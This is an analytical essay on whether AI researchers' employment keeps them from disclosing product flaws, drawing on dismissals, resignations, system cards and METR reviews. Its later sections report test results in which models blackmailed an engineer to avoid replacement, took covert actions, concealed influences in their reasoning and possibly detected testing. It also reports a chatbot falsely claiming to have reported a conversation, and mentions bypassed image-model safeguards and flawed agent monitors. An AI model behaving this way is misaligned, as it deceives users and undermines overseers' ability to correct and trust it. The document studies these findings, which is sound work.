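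The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, it connects the incident to pressure to ship more directly than OpenAI's own account does. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. Nothing suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees, but the public learned of their warning too late for it to be useful.

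### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* linked the firings to an internal power struggle, because Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what information OpenAI thought they had leaked.

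In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive, and that this was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were badly inadequate, and had received a formal warning after sending it to members of the board. By his account, the company told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that concerns he had raised internally led to his departure.

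If Aschenbrenner remembers the conversation correctly, his case is stronger evidence of retaliation than the 2026 dismissals, because the company itself connected his punishment to a complaint. The memo was about a weakness in how OpenAI protected its models, and he had reported it to the people who oversaw the company. But no public document confirms what OpenAI told him, and he admits sharing the other document with outsiders.

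Aschenbrenner's case also slightly weakens the claim that the rules changed without warning in 2026. OpenAI had already dismissed him, a safety researcher, over a document he thought harmless, so its staff had some reason to know that sharing material with outsiders could get them fired. But Aschenbrenner had chosen his own readers, whereas OpenAI had brought in METR and made Korbak its contact.

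Ryan Beiermeister's case is different because OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her did not involve disclosing information. Beiermeister, a product policy executive, opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. KFGO reported that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

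OpenAI's explanation here is more specific than "breach of trust", and it could be true even if her objections had annoyed other executives. To judge it, an outsider would need to know the date and contents of the complaint, and how the company had dealt with similar complaints against people who supported the product. None of this is public. Sayidali and colleagues are right that almost nobody can prove that her dismissal was retaliation, but OpenAI would also find it hard to prove that it was not without publishing details of a confidential complaint.

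Beiermeister had raised her objections inside the company, and the public learned of them in February because the Wall Street Journal reported her dismissal. Dismissing a critic can therefore spread the criticism. A company that only wanted silence might do better to leave the critic out of meetings or move them to another project, which rarely makes the news. Famous dismissals may not show how companies usually discourage employees from speaking.

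### Two posts that employers wanted deleted

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tried to disclose a specific flaw to the public under his own name. In December 2023 he reported finding a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. On December 14 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it was safe.

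In a letter to members of Congress the next month, Jones wrote that Microsoft's legal department had demanded that he delete the post. His manager told him to do it at once, without waiting for the lawyers' reasons. Jones deleted the post and wrote that he never received the reasons. Microsoft and OpenAI said that they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their safety systems.

Jones went public again on January 30, 2024, after sexualised fake images of Taylor Swift spread online. In March he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image tool. He said it produced violent and sexualised images in response to harmless requests, and asked Microsoft to withdraw it or at least stop rating it as suitable for all ages. Microsoft soon blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. He still worked there when he sent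 the letters, so the company had tolerated a good deal of his criticism by then.

This is one of the few cases where we can estimate how long employment delayed a disclosure. Jones made his second attempt 47 days after deleting his first letter. He had tested the tools in his own time, and image generation was not his job, so an ordinary customer could have found the same things, and nobody could have ordered that customer to take down a LinkedIn post. The delay might matter less if the companies were right that the original technique did not work, but outsiders could have helped settle that dispute. The demand that he delete the letter lacked specificity, since by his account Microsoft never gave a reason.

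In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models by their ability to write code. He placed Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below some of OpenAI's models. De Kraker said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned instead.

By the employee's account, xAI objected that his post revealed confidential information by acknowledging that Grok 3 existed. Elon Musk, the company's owner, had already talked about Grok 3 in public many times, so the confidentiality objection looks like a pretext for a complaint about disparagement. A company might reasonably be annoyed with an employee who predicts that its next product will be worse than a competitor's, and the duty of loyalty may well allow it to object on those grounds.

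De Kraker was only guessing how an unfinished model would compare with others, so he had not disclosed a weakness in any useful sense. Customers could test Grok 3 for themselves when it came out later that month. But his colleagues may have concluded that if xAI would not accept an opinion labelled as an opinion, it was presumably even less likely to accept the disclosure of an unpublished test result.

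### General warnings and specific flaws

Anthropic tolerated a far more alarming statement from one of its leaders, Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI firms of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

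Nothing public suggests that Anthropic disciplined him or asked him to delete the post. This is good evidence that a senior employee can say something very unflattering about the company and keep his job. It also fits the company's written commitment on non-disparagement terms.

The same tolerance may not extend to an employee who discloses a flaw in a particular product. Hubinger's statement was a general opinion that revealed no test results or designs. It was also unlikely to send customers to a competitor, because he was describing a problem that no company had solved. NPR reported that some AI executives were themselves calling by then for measures to avert disaster, including slower development. A company would be much less willing to tolerate an employee saying that its model fails a safety test three times as often as its system card says.

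Hubinger is also senior, and he defended Anthropic's intentions while criticising its progress. A junior employee might reasonably doubt that it would be safe to post the same criticism, especially without adding that the company is trying its best.

There is some evidence that employers tolerate more specific statements. In May 2025 Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, posted that the company's new Claude Opus 4 model might try to contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something seriously immoral. The post alarmed a lot of people. Bowman deleted it and said readers were taking it out of context, since the behaviour had appeared in tests that gave the model unusual freedom and instructions. He kept his job, but Anthropic had already published a description of the behaviour in the model's system card, so he could draw attention to this weakness without breaking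 confidentiality.

It is therefore plausible, but far from proven, that employers tolerate general warnings more than disclosures of specific flaws. Jones kept his job after describing specific flaws, although Microsoft had made him take down his first attempt. De Kraker was threatened with dismissal over an opinion that revealed almost nothing. They worked for different companies and held different positions, so the kind of statement they made may not explain why their employers reacted differently. Confidentiality probably explains some of any such difference in tolerance, because a specific flaw is more likely to come from unpublished tests.

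A much better test of a leading AI company's tolerance would be an employee posting an unpublished failure rate under their own name, without permission. The figure would have to be accurate and reveal no method of attack. There seems to be no clear case of this on record, perhaps because employees who have such figures expect the company to respond badly.

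## Researchers who left in order to speak

A company cannot fire researchers who have resigned, but it can still enforce a confidentiality agreement and may control when they can sell shares. What researchers say after leaving therefore helps show which constraint matters most. If they kept quiet mainly because they feared losing their jobs, we would expect them to disclose specific flaws soon after they leave. If confidentiality is the bigger obstacle, we would expect them to speak more frankly about the industry but say little about particular products.

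### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and joined Google in 2013 when it bought his small company for $44 million. He said in a June 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, that he had needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties and could not earn that as an academic. In April 2023, aged 75, he told Google that he was resigning.

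On May 1, 2023, The New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Metz (2023) reported that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that part of him now regretted his life's work. Hinton had signed neither of the two open letters about those risks that came out that spring, and said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. But he also told the newspaper that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology (Fortune, 2023).

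On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected to the article's implication that he had left in order to criticise Google. In his correction, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, he said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly.

Electronic Products & Technology's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* (2023) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs" and decades of contributions rather than arguing with him, and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton also spoke by phone to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but would not discuss the conversation publicly.

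From the first week, Geoffrey Hinton gave his age as part of his explanation for leaving Google. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, adding that his praise of Google would be more credible if he didn't work there. Two days after the New York Times article, he spoke at an MIT Technology Review conference. Sara Brown, who covered it for MIT's business school, wrote that he cited his age and a change in his views about humans and digital intelligence as reasons for leaving.

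His later accounts put more weight on age. In the June 2025 podcast he said that he mainly wanted to retire, because he was making more mistakes when he programmed, and that he had timed his exit so that he could talk freely at the conference. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and told him he could do whatever he liked on the subject. A month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said of the media's favourite version, in which an honest scientist had to leave Google to tell the truth, "It's a great story and it's ..."

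This seems to contradict what he told MIT Technology Review in 2023. He said he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (Fortune, 2023). The two accounts are consistent if "can't" referred to his own conscience and not to Google's rules. He more or less said so when he told One Decision that "you can't bite the hand that feeds you" and that anyone who takes a company's money will inevitably censor themselves.

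Hinton's case is good evidence of self-restraint. He was famous, had made his money and was ready to retire, so Google had little to threaten him with, and by his account it had given him permission to speak. He still felt it would be wrong to say things that damaged the company. A promise not to retaliate would not persuade an employee who feels this way to speak. But plenty of employees criticise their employers with a clear conscience.

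Hinton had also talked about the dangers while still at Google, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. He gave a television interview in late March 2023, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023). When asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was not inconceivable and that he would say no more than that. Within weeks of leaving, he was discussing the same danger at length. His opinions were also changing that spring, so his employment can't explain the whole difference.

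The case is not evidence of suppression. Hinton has never said that anyone at Google asked him to keep quiet, and he disclosed no flaw in a Google product after he left. The closest he came to sharing inside information in his 2025 interviews was a flattering claim that Google had chatbots much like ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT came out and held them back, perhaps to protect its reputation. More than three years after leaving, he was still talking about AI in general. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October 2026 interview, describes his proposal that companies should have to prove an advanced model safe before releasing it, as drug makers do, and his fear that there may be only a year or two left to prepare.

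Google's offer is also weak evidence of how it would treat less eminent researchers. Two years earlier, it had parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell on very different terms.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the field. He had spent about three years in the industry, nearly all of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing them of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and the announcement had passed 115 million views by the next evening.

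Coxon's argument was more careful than those phrases suggest. As Stanciuc explains, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

Axios then asked Coxon about money in an interview. He had no equity in Anthropic because he had left two months before the end of its six-month waiting period. If the company's grants vest evenly over four years, staying those two months would have given him an eighth of his grant. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

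Coxon's shares in OpenAI could gain value when its main rival looks bad, but they are an unlikely motive for his criticism because he had attacked OpenAI in the same words. The vesting date is more relevant, since it gave anyone in his position a strong reason to wait until November. If others do wait, some warnings arrive months late without the employer having done anything. Axios observed that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and had presumably collected their stock.

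Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His most concrete remark about the technology was that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which is a weakness in the testing process. Both companies had already published such findings about their models.

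One of the most widely read resignations in the industry's history contained a judgement about two companies and a prediction, but no new facts about a product. The researcher never claimed to be exposing a flaw, so it would be unfair to fault him for that. However, Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, and readers who expected a whistleblower's evidence would not have found any.

### Other departures, 2024 to 2026

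Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Later that month he joined Anthropic.

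Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as an adviser on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. In his essay *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he found it hard to publish because OpenAI had a high profile and reviewed its output from many angles. He had helped to write several versions of its publication policy and considered some limits reasonable, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw. Fortune (2024) compared his difficulty with that of Helen Toner, a former board member whom Sam Altman had rebuked for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

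Brundage criticized OpenAI more sharply after he left. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) describes Brundage's complaint that a new company post misrepresented the cautious 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model. He could argue this without revealing anything, because OpenAI had explained the launch publicly at the time.

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in late 2024. He announced his departure on X in January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that no lab had a solution to alignment. Unlike most of the researchers in this section, he later wrote about specific problems with OpenAI's products.

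Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter and said he hoped to study poetry. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and in himself, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong.

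Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI the same week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, creating "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She feared that advertising based on it could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI had announced the advertisements itself. Although Hitzig had worked there for two years, she relied on press reports for her claim that the company was already trying to increase daily use of ChatGPT.

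Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that the benchmark results for Llama 4, a model Meta had released the previous April, "were fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to get better scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in the people involved.

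The table compares all eight researchers. Its last column lists what each may well have known but did not publish. Only the researchers and their former employers know how much of this information exists, and whether it was left out because of confidentiality.

| Person | What they disclosed | Opinion or specific fact | What leaving cost | What stayed confidential or unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
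| Hinton | AI may escape human control or help bad actors | Opinion | A job he was ready to retire from | Any flaws he knew of in Google's models |
| Coxon | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing recklessly | Opinion | All his Anthropic equity | What he saw while training models at either company |
| Leike | Safety had lost out to products; his team ran short of computing power | Mostly opinion, with a loosely stated fact about the company | His post; he soon joined a rival | How much computing power the team asked for and received |
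| Brundage | No company is ready for artificial general intelligence | Opinion | His access to inside information | Which papers met resistance; the gaps he described to the board |
| Adler | AI is advancing frighteningly fast; later, particular faults in OpenAI's products | Opinion at first, then specific facts | Not public | Unpublished safety results from his four years there |
| Sharma | Values are hard to act on under pressure | Opinion | Not public | Which decisions he had in mind |
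| Hitzig | Advertising may lead ChatGPT to manipulate people | Opinion about a product already announced | Not public | Internal research on advertising and pricing |
| LeCun | Meta used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks | Specific fact | Probably little, as he was founding a company | Which versions, and how the released model would have scored |

### Does leaving free opinions more than facts?

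The table supports the idea less strongly than it first appears to. Of the eight people listed, only LeCun gave a specific fact about a product when he explained why he left or soon afterwards. But all eight are on the list because they became well known, and an alarming opinion gets more attention than a test result. If opinions were seven times as likely as facts to make the news, we would expect about seven famous opinions and one famous fact even if departing researchers disclosed both equally often. Some of the eight may also have had no flaws to report, since neither Hinton nor Brundage tested products for a living.

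Leike disclosed less under his own name than anonymous sources who knew the same thing. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but gave no figure. Within days, the anonymous sources told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. They could say this because OpenAI could not easily identify them.

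The same contrast appears in the GPT-4o and Bard cases. The specifics came from unnamed insiders and internal documents, while researchers who left and spoke under their own names mostly offered judgements. This suggests that researchers have specific facts they think the public should know, but leave them out when a company could identify them as the source. However, reporters usually grant anonymity only to people who have something specific to tell, which would produce part of the same pattern.

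Adler's case shows that the distinction between opinions and facts is not quite the right one. In October 2025 he published a study of conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom the chatbot had convinced over three weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When Brooks became suspicious, ChatGPT told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. It had no way of doing so, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Adler disclosed this specific and rather serious flaw under his own name, but he found it after he left OpenAI, in a transcript that belonged to the user.

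Leaving therefore freed Adler to publish new facts as well as opinions, because he no longer needed the company's approval and he knew where to look. It did much less to help him disclose facts he had learned at work. He did write about one such problem that month in a New York Times essay. In 2021 his team had found that a role-playing game built on OpenAI's models was producing sexual stories, including some about children. But the events were four years old when the essay appeared, and the press had covered the game at the time.

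Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. He had helped gather the data the company used to train its models, and he came to believe that this use broke copyright law. His public essay on the question relied mainly on published research, so readers could judge his reasoning without knowing what was in the data.

LeCun is the best counterexample, because he described, under his own name, something that had happened inside Meta. But within days of Llama 4's release, outsiders had noticed that the version ranked on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, was not the version Meta had released to the public. Meta could hardly have treated the practice as a secret after that. LeCun confirmed the practice nine months later and indicated that it went beyond LMArena. Employment may have delayed his account by that long, but it did not delay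 the main finding. A less famous engineer without a company of his own might not have spoken even then.

Researchers have also voiced some of these opinions while still employed. In his last few days at OpenAI, Brundage wrote that neither it nor any other leading company was ready for artificial general intelligence, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Evan Hubinger said something more alarming about Anthropic and stayed at the company. For senior researchers at least, leaving may change how comfortable they feel about voicing an opinion more than whether their employer will tolerate it. Hinton described his own case in almost exactly those terms.

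Researchers who resign also become less useful as sources over time. Brundage accepted that he would lose access to some information about the most advanced systems, although in 2024 he thought companies' systems were not far ahead of what the public could use. A researcher who leaves today knows about current models, but within a year most customers will be using newer ones. If a flaw stays confidential for a few years after the researcher who found it leaves, its disclosure may be mainly of historical interest.

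### Other motives

People who leave often have something to gain by speaking out. LeCun's new company is a bet that language models like Llama are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so he benefits if they look bad. He also had a grievance, since Meta had reorganised its AI work around a much younger man, whom he called inexperienced in the same interview. Leike criticised OpenAI less than two weeks before he joined its closest rival. Brundage planned to work on AI policy full time, which would presumably be easier if people thought the policies were urgently needed.

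These motives matter, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that a company is careless or careful about safety. Suppose also that a departing researcher with nothing to gain would accuse a careless company 60% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time. After hearing an accusation, the reader should put the chance that the company is careless at

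0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

Now suppose the researcher is about to launch a competitor and would accuse even a careful company 40% of the time. The same accusation should raise the reader's estimate only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

The percentages are invented, but the accusation from the competitor is clearly much weaker evidence. It is still some evidence if the researcher would be even slightly more likely to accuse a careless company than a careful one.

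Doubts about a former employee's motives matter much less when others can check the claim. Anyone with the test records could find out whether Meta used several versions of Llama 4, whatever LeCun hopes to sell. Confidentiality keeps former employees from giving such evidence and leaves them with opinions, which depend almost entirely on trust. A company that responds to a former employee by pointing to a new job or an old quarrel could often settle the matter faster by releasing the figures.

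Motives also differ a good deal within the group. Coxon gave up his equity and said he was leaving the industry. Hinton retired and spent part of his retirement defending Google. They may have enjoyed the attention, but neither had an obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

### The people who stay

One reasonable objection is that far more researchers stay than leave, and those who stay may disagree with the critics. They see the same models and tests as those who left, so if nearly all of them carry on working, the danger may be smaller than those who resigned say. Some may also know of a fix that those who left had not heard about.

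But staying is a poor guide to what people think. If 3 of 100 researchers resign over a danger they all know about, outsiders can't tell whether the other 97 consider it trivial. Perhaps 60 of the 100 consider it serious, and 57 of those stay because they have families and unvested equity, or because they expect to do more good inside.

Some evidence suggests that the second picture is closer to the truth about general fears. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. In an internal chat seen by The New York Times, a colleague wrote that he had only said in public what staff had been telling each other, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described private dinners and encrypted chats where people in the industry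 were organising to raise awareness of the risks, and some of them wanted to ask executives for a pause. Similarly, Coxon thought his colleagues saw the danger but stayed because they expected someone worse to take their place at the front.

None of this shows what share of the staff agreed with Coxon. Chats reach newspapers through people who want them published, and staff who found his posts silly had less reason to reply. The Pacing the Frontier petition at OpenAI is firmer evidence, though someone could sign a petition about the speed of the whole industry and still think their own employer does its safety work well.

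The evidence also concerns the future of AI, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether a particular product is safe to sell today. Coxon's colleagues could publicly support or dispute what he said because it was a judgement. If he had instead posted an unpublished failure rate, a colleague who knew that the test was badly designed, or that the true figure was worse, could not have said so without breaking the same agreement.

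## What companies disclose about their own products, and what studies find

The cases so far mostly concern people who fell out with their employers. Most AI researchers never do, and some publish unflattering facts about their companies' products as part of their job. These disclosures are the strongest evidence against the claim that employment keeps weaknesses secret, because the companies could have stopped them and did not.

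### Damaging results that companies published

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test set in an invented company. The model read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails indicated that the replacement would share the model's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic disclosed that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

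A month later Aengus Lynch and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which reported a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. A company that reviewed papers mainly to protect its image would probably not have approved a comparison in which its newest model tied for worst.

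Another Anthropic team, led by Yanda Chen, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to the questions and examined cases where the model had used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This was a problem for the whole industry, since companies rely partly on reading a model's reasoning to check for misbehavior.

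OpenAI has published results that make a new product look worse than an old one. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that, on a test of questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers to 33% and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that o3 had taken covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, in 13% of tests designed to elicit them. Special training cut the rate to 0.4%, but the researchers warned that part of the improvement might come from the model recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI later hired and then dismissed one of the co-authors, Mikita Balesni.

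Google DeepMind researchers helped build FACTS, a set of four benchmarks for factual accuracy, and published the results in December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8%, and no model reached 70%.

In its 186-page Risk Report of August 2026, which covered the previous six months, Anthropic disclosed a failure that outsiders probably could not have found. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests had an eleven-month gap in their protection against known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. The company raised its risk ratings in two of four areas, though neither went above "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of such reports but had changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that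 it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

These companies do well when compared with what someone with the same knowledge but no employer would have done. Anthropic published the first blackmail figure on the day it released the model, and OpenAI did the same with o3's false answers. An independent researcher could not have published much sooner, and would have needed the companies' help to test either model before release.

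Some of these findings hurt the companies less than one might think. A model that can plot blackmail from a set of emails is also impressive, and a company won't lose many customers over a flaw that every competitor shares. The FACTS results were poor in absolute terms but put Google's model first. o3's false answers are harder to discount for these reasons, because customers dislike false answers and the better model was OpenAI's own. The classifier gap is even harder to discount, because it was Anthropic's own mistake and had nothing to do with how capable the models were.

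But the company approved every one of these disclosures. A system card is the company's own statement, and even when researchers choose a paper's subject, they still have to get the draft through review. The disclosures therefore show that companies are willing to release a lot, but not what happens when a researcher wants to publish a result and the company does not.

### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

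Outside evaluators sometimes see both what a company publishes and what it holds back. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Speeding up AI research counts as a dangerous capability because a model that helps build its successor may leave people less time to find the successor's faults.

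Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study for which METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and took no payment. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

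Under the project's terms, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up.

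This reason is believable, since a rival would want to know which research methods were working. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder who had earlier explained the company's non-disparagement agreements, defended the redactions on these grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but thought them an acceptable condition for getting the report at all.

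Anthropic's redactions had a fairly serious drawback, though, because readers cannot check the claim that AI caused most of the change in benchmark scores. They can see that the scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and that other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic removed some of the material that explained why METR believed the claim. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the full version, and so also had to rely on the evaluators' word.

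Redactions on this scale seem to be unusual. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version of the report left out, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed how Anthropic had judged the risk of its models misbehaving. Anthropic could have vetoed the review outright, but it removed nothing.

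The same month, METR and Redwood Research described vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its own AI agents, as Bot Mutiny also reported. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems. So companies have let METR publish some embarrassing findings, and Anthropic cut most heavily where the evidence would have helped a competitor. A handful of reviews is limited evidence, but they suggest that companies withhold more from METR's readers to protect commercial secrets than to avoid embarrassment.

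### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's August report is harder to interpret so charitably. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed the company's public message at the time that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

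METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A year's worth of progress at the old speed would take 185 days at 1.97 times that speed and 183 days at twice that speed.

The gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI progress as dramatically accelerated once the company observes or expects a doubling that it can plausibly attribute to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it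 expected from future models.

The public statement in August was true as far as anyone can tell, and Anthropic may have believed that its estimate was on the high side. But the statement left out the admission that would have mattered most to a careful reader, which would not have taught a competitor how to do anything. This is a documented case of softening. Nobody has said who shortened the passage or whether any employee objected, so the case shows something about the company's choices but little about its researchers' freedom.

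In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including tests on internal research tasks and a survey of how staff used the models.

METR is an imperfect stand-in for a researcher with no employer, because it depends on the companies for access. It acknowledged that it might lose access if it criticised redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

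Even so, METR could tell the public that the company had removed important evidence, a right that employees usually don't have when company review cuts the main result from their paper.

### The transparency index

Individual reports can't show whether companies in general are becoming more open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, tried to measure this by scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself and how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

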